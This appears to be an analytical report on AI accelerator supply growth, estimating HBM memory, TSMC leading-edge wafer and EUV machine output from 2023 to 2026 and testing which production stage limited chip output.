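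| Q2 2024 | $3.5 billion | +40% | |
| Q3 2024 | $4.9 billion | +40% | |
| Q4 2024 | $7.5 billion | +53% | |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5 billion | −13% | 2.6 |
| Q2 2025 | $7.9 billion | +22% | 2.3 |
| Q3 2025 | $9.5 billion | +20% | 1.9 |
| Q4 2025 | $11.2 billion | +18% | 1.5 |

The quarterly estimates add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion, close to the yearly totals. This is weak evidence that any single quarter's estimate is right, because Epoch AI considered the yearly totals when choosing among possible estimates. Epoch AI is more confident in the yearly totals than in the quarterly estimates.

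Comparing first quarters gives growth of 2.6 times, comparing fourth quarters gives 1.5, and comparing yearly totals gives 1.9. The yearly totals are the safest choice.

### Chinese stockpiling and the dip in early 2025

Much of the discrepancy between quarters comes from Chinese companies buying heavily before American export controls on HBM took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December alone. Epoch AI assumes these were mostly 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which makes them worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four such stacks, so the shipment held enough memory for about 1.75 million accelerators.

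Epoch AI's estimates of who used the memory support this account. The share of HBM supply that did not go to the four large American chip designers fell from 36% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 15% a quarter later. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that this share also includes unused supply and errors in the model.

Without about $1.5 billion of December sales to China, revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 would have been about $6 billion. The dip in early 2025 would disappear, and growth from that quarter to the fourth quarter of 2025 would rise from 1.5 to 1.9 times. This correction is probably somewhat too large, since Chinese companies would have bought some HBM that month anyway. Because HBM takes more than two quarters to make, Samsung must have met the December surge by selling stock or redirecting memory already in production, rather than by starting new wafers after the rush began.

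Nvidia's use of HBM rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.9. This is a misleading measure of growth in total supply because the controls left more memory for American designers.

Governments would probably have to negotiate a compute cap in public, which could set off similar stockpiling of memory. If the cap then collapsed, the first new chips might use this stored memory and appear sooner than factory capacity alone would allow. This is an inference from one set of export controls. Inspectors under a strict cap might also find and count the stock.

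### Growth in bits and wafers

Physical estimates avoid the problem of prices, but most of the published ones are forecasts. In March 2024 Wu expected the supply of HBM bits to grow by about 260% that year. That means 3.6 times the 2023 level, and a reader who takes it as 2.6 times understates the forecast by more than a quarter. A later TrendForce forecast, which TechPowerUp reproduced, had demand growing by nearly 200% in 2024, or almost threefold, and then doubling in 2025. (The wording could also mean that the growth rate would double, but that would imply a fivefold rise in one year.)

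Together, these forecasts imply that high-bandwidth memory output, measured in bits, grew by a factor of 6 to 7 between 2023 and 2025, doubling every eight or nine months. The true figure may be lower, because Wu's forecast came before Samsung's delays with HBM3E, the main HBM generation in 2025.

Wafer capacity gives a slower growth rate. Wu expected SK Hynix to have capacity for about 120,000 HBM wafers per month at the end of 2024. In late September 2024, TrendForce (2024) reported that SK Hynix planned to add 25% to its capacity during 2025, and that Samsung planned to go from 120,000 to 170,000 wafers per month. Micron's figures come from a separate TrendForce article that cites *Commercial Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper.

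| Producer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (planned) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 120,000 | 170,000 | 1.4 |
| SK Hynix | 120,000 | 150,000 | 1.25 |
| Micron | 25,000 | 60,000 | 2.4 |
| Total | 265,000 | 380,000 | 1.4 |

*Commercial Times* also gave a three-company total of 540,000 for the end of 2025, which is 42% more than the sum in the table, probably because it uses a different definition of capacity. An analyst who compared 265,000 with 540,000 would conclude that capacity had doubled, when much of the increase came from the change in definition.

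Better yields could explain part of the gap between wafer growth and bit growth. If yield rose from 55% to 75%, each wafer would provide 36% more good memory. With 1.4 times as many wafers, output would nearly double. The 75% figure is hypothetical, so this calculation shows only that the two growth rates can both be right.

No plan in the table covers 2022 or 2026, and it would be unwise to extend the growth rates of 2024 and 2025 to earlier or later years. HBM output grew quickly partly because producers converted lines from ordinary DRAM. Wu's forecast of 250,000 HBM wafers per month for the end of 2024 was 14% of all DRAM capacity, which implies a total of about 1.8 million. The planned 380,000 would be 21% of that total, and doubling that again would bring the share to 43%. Further growth would then depend mostly on new fabs or better yields. TrendForce's May 2024 release put HBM at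 35% by the end of 2024, but as a share of only the wafers made with advanced DRAM processes.

This history suggests that memory output could recover quickly after a cap if phones and PCs had kept DRAM fabs busy in the meantime. Producers would already have the wafers, but they would still need TSV equipment and people who could run it. Although Micron was already a large and skilled maker of ordinary memory, Asiae's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reported in 2024 that the company would reach only about 20,000 wafers per month, half of what the industry had expected, mainly because it lacked experience with TSVs.

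Converting growth in bits to growth in chips also requires adjusting for the memory in each chip. If all accelerator production switched from Nvidia's H200, with 141 GB, to the B300, with 288 GB, doubling the output of bits would support 2% fewer chips than before.

### Samsung's long wait for qualification

Samsung had about 45% of the installed capacity in the table, but for a long time it could not sell Nvidia its newest memory, HBM3E. In May 2024, when SK Hynix and Micron were already shipping HBM3E to Nvidia, TrendForce expected Samsung to qualify by the end of June. By September all three had submitted samples of the 12-high version, and Samsung was behind the other two. Samsung announced on 30 October 2025 that it was supplying HBM3E to Nvidia, according to Financial News (2025), a South Korean newspaper.

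The announcement came 16 months after the expected date. The delay for any one product may have been shorter, because customers test the 8-high and 12-high versions separately and Samsung may have started deliveries before announcing them.

The wafer table provides a way to estimate how Samsung's qualification affected Nvidia's supply. At the end of 2024, SK Hynix and Micron together had capacity for 145,000 wafers per month. Once Samsung qualified, Nvidia could buy from all three companies, which planned to have a combined capacity of 380,000 by the end of 2025. The capacity available to Nvidia for HBM3E would have grown by a factor of 2.6, while installed capacity grew by a factor of 1.4. This assumes that each company could use all its lines for HBM3E.

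During the wait, Samsung sold older memory to Chinese companies, and Wu expected it to supply AMD's MI300 accelerator. An analyst who counted all of Samsung's capacity as supply for Nvidia's newest chips in 2024 would have overestimated how many Nvidia could make.

HBM sales can rise very quickly once a customer approves the product. In Financial News' *Samsung Electronics Completes Development of HBM4 and Ships Samples* (2025), Samsung appears to put its HBM sales volume growth in the third quarter of 2025 at around 85% over the previous quarter, though the English translation is ambiguous. An increase of that size would have had to come from existing lines or stock, because no producer could build and equip a fab in three months.

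After a cap, a producer might have working equipment and still have to wait for customers to approve its memory. A government in a hurry could tell chip designers to accept less testing, at the risk of more failed accelerators. Both points are inferences from Samsung's case.

### Supply in late 2026

All three producers have sold most or all of their HBM for 2027. SK Hynix made the strongest claim, saying on its October 2026 earnings call that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, according to the Korean news site iNews24 in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). Its sold-out claim includes sales still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam,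 2026). The requests probably overstate demand, because customers have a reason to ask for more than they need during a shortage. The signed contracts are better evidence because SK Hynix takes deposits from customers.

Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects memory to remain short in 2028, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). It says the next generations, HBM4E and HBM5, will need larger dies and more metal-wiring steps, so each wafer will produce fewer chips. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Micron has agreements for most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron expects memory supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

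Rising prices make revenue a poor guide to output in this period. Compared with a year earlier, SK Hynix's total revenue was 4.3 times as high in the third quarter of 2026, and Micron's was almost five times as high in its latest quarter, but neither company's production grew nearly as much. To estimate physical growth, an analyst has to divide the growth factor for revenue by the growth factor for price. If HBM revenue doubled while the average price per gigabyte rose by 50%, output would have grown by a factor of only 1.33.

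Some customers are responding to the shortage by choosing shorter stacks. According to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), SK Hynix explained that buyers with a limited supply of memory want more stacks so that they can build more accelerators. Switching from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E would produce 50% more stacks from the same number of dies. Each HBM4E die holds more, which would make up for much of the capacity lost per stack. Counting stacks would therefore overstate growth in bits in 2027.

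New plants will add capacity over several years.

| Plant | Stage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | Full capacity | End of 2026 |
| SK Hynix, first Yongin fab, South Korea | First cleanroom complete | February 2027 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana, United States | Cleanroom in operation | Second half of 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana, United States | Volume production of HBM4E | Third quarter of 2029 |
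| Micron, new fabs | Additional output | 2028 and later |

*SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026) gives the February date for Yongin, and *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (Reuters, 2026) gives the Indiana dates. The Indiana plant will package HBM, so it will need DRAM wafers from elsewhere. Adding its output to the Korean fabs' output would count some of the same memory twice.

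SK Hynix has also brought its full Yongin plan forward by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet the demand it expects (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). In August it committed another $38.1 billion to fabs in Yongin and Cheongju (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*). It plans to put up the buildings early, open the cleanrooms in phases and install equipment as demand requires, so a finished building is weak evidence of output.

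The remaining delay can be estimated roughly from M15X. Financial News reported that SK Hynix had just opened that plant's cleanroom and begun installing equipment in October 2025, which means the plant would take about 14 months to reach full capacity. At the same pace, Yongin's first cleanroom would be full around April 2028, and the last machines installed there would not contribute finished HBM until late that year.

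## Estimating the growth of leading-edge wafer output

AI chips are made on the same kinds of leading-edge logic wafers as phone and PC chips, so a forecaster needs to estimate both how many wafers fabs produce and what share of them goes into AI chips. World output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew by about half from 2024 to 2025, while the number used by the four largest AI chip designers roughly doubled.

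### Revenue divided by price

TSMC reports what percentage of its wafer revenue comes from each node, but not how many wafers it makes at each. Epoch AI estimates the number with a simple division:

wafers shipped = revenue from the node / price per wafer

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers and $10.08 billion from 5 nm wafers. Customers negotiate wafer prices privately, so Epoch AI uses a central price estimate and a range for each node.

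| Node | At the low price | At the central price | At the high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm | 471,000 ($17,000) | 401,000 ($20,000) | 364,000 ($22,000) |
| 5 nm | 630,000 ($16,000) | 576,000 ($17,500) | 531,000 ($19,000) |
| Both | 1,101,000 | 977,000 | 895,000 |

Dividing the central total by TSMC's assumed 90% share of world capacity gives world output of about 1.09 million wafers for the quarter. Epoch AI allows that share to vary from 85% to 95%. Combining the lowest prices with the lowest share gives 1.30 million wafers, and combining the highest prices with the highest share gives 0.94 million. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true figure is probably well inside this range.

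TSMC's published percentages are shares of wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and other services. *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives total revenue of $33.7 billion and a 3 nm share of 28%. Multiplying these gives $9.4 billion, or 472,000 wafers. Epoch AI's figures imply that wafer revenue was only about 85% of total revenue, so this wafer count is 18% too high.

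Node names can also cause double counting. TSMC's revenue for the 5 nm family already includes wafers sold as "4 nm", such as those for Nvidia's B200 and B300. These cost slightly more than other 5 nm wafers, about $18,500 each by Epoch AI's estimate. If all the 5 nm revenue had come from 4 nm wafers, the estimated number of wafers in the family would be about 5% lower.

SemiAnalysis has published its own estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments in 2025.

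| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Price implied by SemiAnalysis' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Q2 | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Q3 | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Q4 | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's 3 nm total for 2025 is 8% higher than SemiAnalysis'. Epoch AI's fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low, since dividing TSMC's revenue by SemiAnalysis' counts gives a higher price in every quarter. The comparison supports the general level of the 3 nm estimates, but it doesn't cover 5 nm wafers or 2024, so it can't confirm the growth rate from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI's figures for both years show 3 nm output growing by 79%, but replacing its 2025 figure with SemiAnalysis' lowers the growth to 66%.

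### Growth from 2024 to 2025

Adding Epoch AI's central estimates of world output at the two nodes gives the following totals.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 466,000 | 762,000 | 1.64 |
| Q2 | 566,000 | 927,000 | 1.64 |
| Q3 | 626,000 | 1,055,000 | 1.69 |
| Q4 | 837,000 | 1,085,000 | 1.30 |
| Full year | 2,495,000 | 3,829,000 | 1.53 |

Output of 3 nm wafers grew by a factor of 1.8 and output of 5 nm wafers by 1.4. The yearly multiple of 1.53 is the best single figure for the period, although growth had slowed by the end of 2025. The fourth-quarter multiple is low partly because 3 nm output had jumped by half in the last three months of 2024, which raised the starting point.

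Uncertainty about the price level hardly affects these growth rates. If the price of a 3 nm wafer was the same in both years, it cancels out of the calculation. Pairing the low price for one node with the high price for the other moves the combined growth factor only between 1.52 and 1.56. A price rise between the two years would matter more. If TSMC charged 5% more per wafer in 2025, output grew by a factor of 1.46, and if it charged 10% more, by 1.40. The evidence supports growth of roughly 40% to 55%.

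### New capacity and fuller use of old capacity

A fab can increase output by adding lines or by running its existing lines closer to their limit. The two effects multiply:

growth in output = growth in capacity × growth in utilisation

TSMC said that higher utilisation (the share of capacity in use) was a main reason its gross margin rose in 2025, so its capacity must have grown more slowly than its output. It did not say how much utilisation rose, and its statement covered all its fabs, including those making older chips.

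If utilisation of the 3 nm and 5 nm lines rose from 80% to 95%, to use invented figures, capacity grew by a factor of 1.53 / (95 / 80), or 1.29. If it rose from 90% to 95%, capacity grew by a factor of 1.45. The 1.53-fold growth in output is best treated as an upper limit on the growth in leading-edge capacity that year.

Some of the growth came from new lines, such as those in TSMC's first Arizona fab, which entered high-volume production at the end of 2024. TSMC also says it is getting more wafers from its existing equipment.

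TSMC's profit margin is an unreliable guide to utilisation because new processes distort it. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4% even though customers could not get enough advanced wafers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2 nm chips, which were still expensive to make.

### Spare wafers in 2023

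Demand for AI chips surged during TSMC's 2023 downturn, when the company had spare wafer capacity. Its revenue fell by 6.2% in the second quarter. On the July earnings call, TSMC's chief executive agreed with an analyst that almost every application except AI would be weak in the second half of the year. Server AI processors made up only 6% of revenue, so a 50% increase in their sales would have raised total revenue by 3%, too little to offset the decline elsewhere.

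The record for 2023 therefore shows how quickly TSMC could redirect spare wafers to AI chips, but it is weak evidence of how quickly TSMC could build more capacity. The 5 nm family contributed 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2023, when total revenue was $15.7 billion. If wafers made up 85% of total revenue, as in late 2025, and 5 nm-family wafers cost $17,500 each, TSMC shipped about 229,000 of them that quarter. Epoch AI's estimate for the same quarter of 2024 is 370,000, or 1.6 times as many. Some of that increase must have come from refilling idle lines, so 1.6 overstates how fast TSMC added capacity.

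The early growth in 3 nm output is also poor evidence of a response to ChatGPT. TSMC was already making 3 nm chips in volume by July 2023, for phones as well as high-performance computing, so it must have planned and equipped those lines before the surge in AI demand.

After a compute cap, there would be similar slack if the production lines that once made AI chips had sat idle but still worked. If phone and PC makers had taken over those lines, AI chip designers would have to win them back. Both cases are inferences, and they imply different forecasts for the first year.

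### How AI chips grew faster than wafer output

In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' share of advanced logic wafers was about 7.1% in 2024 and about 10% in 2025, slightly below its other estimate of 12%. Dividing the $7.0 billion it estimates the four spent on logic in 2025 by TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm revenue of $63.5 billion gives 11%, a reasonable central value. The 7.1% and 10% figures are better for measuring growth because they come from the same calculation.

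Based on those shares of the yearly totals, the four designers used about 177,000 wafers in 2024 and 383,000 in 2025. Their use grew by a factor of 2.2, while total output grew by a factor of 1.53. They took only about 15% of the additional wafers, and everyone else's supply rose by almost half, so AI chip designers did not have to take wafers away from phone makers to double their own supply.

Expanding AI chip supply by taking wafers from other customers becomes harder as AI's share of output rises. If AI's share is s, total output stops growing, and all other customers give up a tenth of their wafers to AI chips, then AI chip supply grows by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × (1 − s) / s. Even if the other customers gave up all their wafers, it could grow by a factor of no more than 1 / s.

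| AI's share of wafers | Growth if others give up a tenth | Growth if others give up everything |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.3 times | 14 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 10 times |
| 20% | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.1 times | 2 times |

AI's share of leading-edge wafers grew by a factor of 1.4 between 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would pass half in 2030, and AI chips could not outgrow total wafer output for much longer after that.

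The share may already be higher than Epoch AI's estimate, which covers only four designers. TSMC said AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. Subtracting the $8.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four designers spent on CoWoS leaves $12 billion to $15 billion. If all of that paid for 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, AI chips accounted for 20% to 23% of TSMC's revenue from those nodes. That range is probably too high, since the remainder may include other services and chips made on older nodes. But anyone using 10% to calculate how much room AI chips have left to grow should also try 20%.

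The combined output of both nodes also overstates the room for AI chips that need 3 nm. Only 37% of the wafers in the 2025 total were 3 nm. If the four designers' 383,000 wafers had all been 3 nm, they would have taken 27% of that node's output. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers combined, so AI companies moving to 3 nm would have to compete with Apple for supply.

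The number of finished chips also depends on die yield. Epoch AI estimates that yields at advanced nodes are typically 50% to 85%, with large dies at the lower end, so die yield has more room to improve than packaging yield. Designs that put more large dies in each package, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, reduce the number of chips per wafer.

After a cap that had held down AI chip production, AI's share of wafers might be very small. If fabs had stayed busy with other products, reallocating wafers could multiply the supply of logic for AI chips several times over without new fabs. This is an inference, and it requires other customers to give up wafers, either for money or under government orders. Reallocation would not increase the supply of HBM or packaging.

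### The shortage of 2026

By 2026 the spare capacity of 2023 was gone. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes and its CoWoS packaging were in short supply. Nvidia and Apple still held most of TSMC's advanced capacity, but Amazon's chip division had recently obtained more 3 nm wafers.

TSMC has responded in part by converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm. Conversion raises 3 nm output at the expense of 5 nm, so an estimate of new capacity has to combine the two nodes. From the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's 3 nm output rose by 20%, from 332,000 wafers to 400,000. Its estimate for 5 nm fell from 617,000 to 576,000, so the total rose by only 3%. Conversion could explain this pattern, but so could a change in what customers ordered.

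For AI chips, converting a line to a newer process is useful only when the design needs that process. Blackwell uses the 5 nm family, so a 5 nm line converted to a newer process can no longer make its dies. Newer processes also tend to need more equipment for each wafer. TSMC says that 2 nm capacity costs substantially more to build than the same amount of 3 nm capacity.

TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025. 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* that 2 nm rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third. Total third-quarter revenue was $46.7 billion. If wafers again made up 85% of that, 2 nm brought in about $3.2 billion, three times as much as in the previous quarter. That is about 106,000 wafers, or 35,000 a month, at an assumed price of $30,000 per wafer, and 127,000 wafers at $25,000. Any comparison of 2026 with earlier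 years should add 2 nm as a third node, because a series that included only 3 nm and 5 nm would omit these wafers.

TSMC is adding 3 nm capacity, but slowly. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October earnings call, says that TSMC will build another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and that the company expects volume production there in the first half of 2028. TSMC's second Arizona fab, where workers are installing equipment, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

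### Lithography machines as a check

Leading-edge fabs need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, so its sales limit how much leading-edge capacity the industry can add.

| Year | EUV machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 41 | Estimated from revenue |
| 2023 | 53 | Counted in sales |
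| 2024 | 44 | Counted in sales, including 2 high-NA |
| 2025 | 48 | Counted in sales, including 4 high-NA |
| 2026 | about 65 | Planned capacity, excluding high-NA |

The 2023 figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML triples order bookings in Q4 2023*, the next two from ASML's *Financial performance*, and the last from ASML (2026). A summary of *ASML Holding N.V. Q4 FY2023 Earnings Call* gives EUV revenue of €9.1 billion in 2023, up 30%, which implies about €7.0 billion in 2022. At the average 2023 price of €172 million, that revenue equals 41 machines, though the true number would be somewhat higher if machines were cheaper in 2022. High-NA machines are a newer type that can print finer patterns, and TSMC doesn't plan to use them until 2030.

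ASML can record a sale after the machine has left the factory, so the number of machines it counts in a year's sales can differ from the number it ships. In 2023 it counted 53 in sales but shipped 42. The 2026 figure is also not a count of shipments, and ASML could deliver fewer than 65.

Annual sales stayed between 44 and 53 machines from 2023 to 2025, while wafer output grew by half in 2025. Steady sales can keep adding a similar number of wafers to capacity each year because new machines add to those already installed.

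The machines also became faster. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, most standard EUV machines that ASML sold in 2025 could process 220 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model. Forty-four of the newer machines can therefore process as many wafers as about 60 older ones. Revenue is no better a measure of added capacity, since ASML's EUV revenue grew by 39% in 2025 while the number of machines grew by 9%.

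A rough calculation can show whether new machines could account for the growth in wafer output. Suppose a machine runs for 60% of the 720 hours in a month and each wafer passes through it 20 times.

220 × 720 × 0.6 / 20 = about 4,750 wafers per month for each machine

Average world output at the two nodes rose by about 111,000 wafers per month from 2024 to 2025. That increase would require about 23 of the newer machines or 32 of the older ones. ASML sold 42 standard machines in 2024, enough to supply all the growth if more than half went to leading-edge logic. But memory makers also buy EUV machines, and ASML does not say how many went to each group. New equipment could therefore have produced all the growth, but these figures are not enough to determine how much came from new lines and how much from idle ones.

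The same method gives a rough limit for the next expansion. If half of the 65 machines planned for 2026 go to leading-edge logic, they could add capacity for about 154,000 wafers per month, or 43% of output at the end of 2025. If 2 nm wafers need 25 passes instead of 20, the increase falls to 34%. Upgrades to installed machines would raise both estimates somewhat.

ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard machines by 30% in 2027, to about 85. In July it was considering another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. By October it wanted to go beyond that because it expected its planned supply to fall short of demand in both years, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). If a cap collapsed, a shortage of these machines would probably matter only after chipmakers had refilled idle lines and taken wafers from other products. This inference assumes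 that ASML had kept its own factories and suppliers working during the cap.

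## Finding which stage held back chip output

Packaging, memory and leading-edge wafer output all grew quickly in 2025, but their growth rates do not show which one limited chip output. A stage can double its capacity and still hold back output if it started far enough behind demand. Several other kinds of evidence can identify the limiting stage, though each can mislead in its own way.

### Tests for a binding stage

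The simplest test is the share of a stage's supply that goes into AI chips. When that share is close to 100%, AI chip designers have almost no other buyers to outbid, so they can get more only if the stage expands. A low share is harder to interpret, because it doesn't necessarily mean the stage has spare capacity. AI chips used about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025, but phone and PC makers used much of the rest.

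Sold-out notices help identify the stage holding back output when they come from a supplier of that stage, as SK Hynix's do for memory. A notice about finished chips shows only that some stage is short. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* reported in July 2023 that Nvidia's H100 would remain sold out until early 2024, but a shortage of memory, packaging or server assembly could have caused that. Customers also tend to be optimistic about what they need. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C. C. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast but not the total, so TSMC had to make its own judgement.

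Price rises are a good sign of a shortage in memory but a poor one at TSMC. Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, and Wei joked on the same call that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%. He said TSMC would not raise prices four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive it. TSMC can therefore be very short of capacity while its prices change little. Prices can also rise at stages that make no part of an accelerator's computing die, such as the foundries running older processes that Chen (2026) described in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*.

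Unfinished goods tend to pile up in front of the stage that limits output. But customers also stockpile parts they expect to run short, so a growing stock of memory could mean that packaging can't keep up or that buyers fear a memory shortage.

The most direct test is whether chip output rises when a stage expands. If packaging capacity grows by 20% and chip output grows by about as much, packaging was probably the limit. If output hardly changes, the limit was probably somewhere else. The test works best when nothing else changes, which is rare in this industry.

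### Epoch AI's consumption model

Epoch AI applies the first test to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its calculation has five steps.

1. **Count the chips sold.** Epoch AI estimates quarterly sales of each chip type, partly from the designers' revenue.
2. **Shift them back in time.** It moves each chip from the quarter of sale to the quarter when production used the parts. The central lag is ten weeks for logic wafers and eight weeks for packaging and memory.
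3. **Correct for inventory.** It adds chips and parts that companies had made or bought but not yet sold, including chips that export controls left unsold.
4. **Convert chips into parts.** It calculates the logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and memory that those chips needed.
5. **Divide by supply.** It compares the result with its estimate of total supply in the same quarter.

The lags depend on what the supply figures measure. Wafer supply comes from TSMC's revenue, so Epoch AI counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes and ships it. Packaging supply is the capacity of a production line, so Epoch AI counts a CoWoS wafer when it enters the line. A quarter has 13 weeks, so a ten-week lag puts 10/13 of logic use in the quarter before the sale and 3/13 in the quarter of sale. For packaging and memory, Epoch AI uses a rounded split of two-thirds and one-third. The true lags vary, perhaps from 8 to 14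 weeks for logic and from 6 to 10 for packaging.

Inventory requires the most guesswork. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of it in January 2026, including $3.8 billion in raw materials, $8.8 billion in unfinished goods and $8.8 billion in finished goods. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of the total to data-centre chips and assumes that about 70% of the unfinished ones had reached packaging. It then divides the value by what a chip costs to make, because companies value inventory at cost. Dividing by the selling price is an easy mistake that greatly undercounts the chips. For example, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, worth about $2.4 billion at Epoch AI's production cost figure of $3,480 each. Dividing that $2.4 billion by a hypothetical selling price of $30,000 would give only about 81,000 chips.

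The conversions in the fourth step are:

logic wafers = chips / (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because of the parts lost in failed packages.

Suppose a chip like the H100, with one computing die and 80 GB of memory, sells 300,000 units in the second quarter of 2024 and 390,000 in the third. Another 20,000 units used up parts in the second quarter but remain unsold. Assume 60 dies per logic wafer with a yield of 65%, 25 packages per CoWoS wafer with a yield of 97%, and memory at $13 per gigabyte. These inputs are invented, but the supply figures are Epoch AI's estimates for the second quarter, and CoWoS capacity comes from the straight-line series.

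| Second quarter of 2024 | Logic | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, after the lag | 369,000 | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Chips, with unsold stock | 389,000 | 380,000 | 380,000 |
| Parts used | 10,300 wafers | 15,700 wafers | $407 million |
| World supply | 566,000 wafers | 69,400 wafers | $3.5 billion |
| Share of supply | 2% | 23% | 12% |

The chip takes 2% of the world's leading-edge wafers and 23% of its CoWoS packaging capacity. Leaving out the lag would reduce the calculated packaging share to 19%. When sales are growing, this omission makes every stage look less constrained than it was.

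### The sequence from 2023 to 2025

The model does not cover 2023, but reports from that year make it easy to rule out wafer supply as the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis reported that TSMC was using less than 70% of its 5 nm capacity and that Nvidia had no trouble getting more. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them almost finished in a "die bank", where they were to stay until the later stages could handle them. The inventory test is meant to detect this kind of pile-up. TSMC records revenue from such wafers only when it completes them, so a revenue-based estimate would date them too late.

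Nvidia was preparing to ship more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. With the yields and counts from the example above, that would take about 10,600 logic wafers a quarter, less than 5% of the roughly 229,000 5 nm-family wafers that TSMC shipped in the second quarter of 2023. It would also take about 5,500 CoWoS wafers a month, more than two-thirds of the 8,000-wafer monthly capacity that DIGITIMES reported for TSMC in mid-2023.

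It is harder to show that packaging was tighter than memory in 2023. SemiAnalysis argued that both already served mostly AI customers and had used up their spare capacity in the first quarter. SK Hynix was the only company shipping HBM3, the H100's memory, in volume. SemiAnalysis still called CoWoS packaging the real bottleneck, and Patel and colleagues expected it to keep GPUs scarce through the second quarter of 2024. TSMC's account is consistent with this, but it covers only the stages TSMC runs. According to Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Bullish on AI in Long Term* (2023), Wei expected to roughly double CoWoS capacity and thought the shortage would ease towards the end of 2024.

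TSMC beat that plan, but the shortage did not ease on time. The four designers used almost all of the larger supply.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS supply | Share of HBM supply |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Epoch AI concludes from these shares that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory replaced it during 2025. It calls logic a "softer constraint" in both years because AI chip designers could still outbid other buyers of wafers.

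The expansion test gives some support to the change in 2025. On the straight-line series, CoWoS supply grew by 20% between the first and second quarters, from about 125,000 wafers to 149,000. The designers' share fell from 99% to 83%, so their use stayed at about 124,000 wafers. More packaging did not lead to more packaged chips that quarter, which suggests that something else limited output. It may not have been memory, because new export rules stopped Nvidia's sales of H20 chips in April, and some of the spare capacity was for CoWoS-S, while Blackwell chips needed CoWoS-L. The designers' use rose by about a third between the second and fourth quarters, in step with supply.

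HBM good enough for Nvidia's newest chips may have run short in late 2024, even though the designers used only 64% of all HBM. Much of the rest was probably older memory that Chinese companies were stockpiling, which those chips could not use.

### What the four designers spent

The designers' spending on components rose from $22.0 billion in 2024 to $52.1 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for $19.4 billion of the increase.

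| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3 |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1 |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6 |
| Other parts, such as circuit boards | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9 |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4 |

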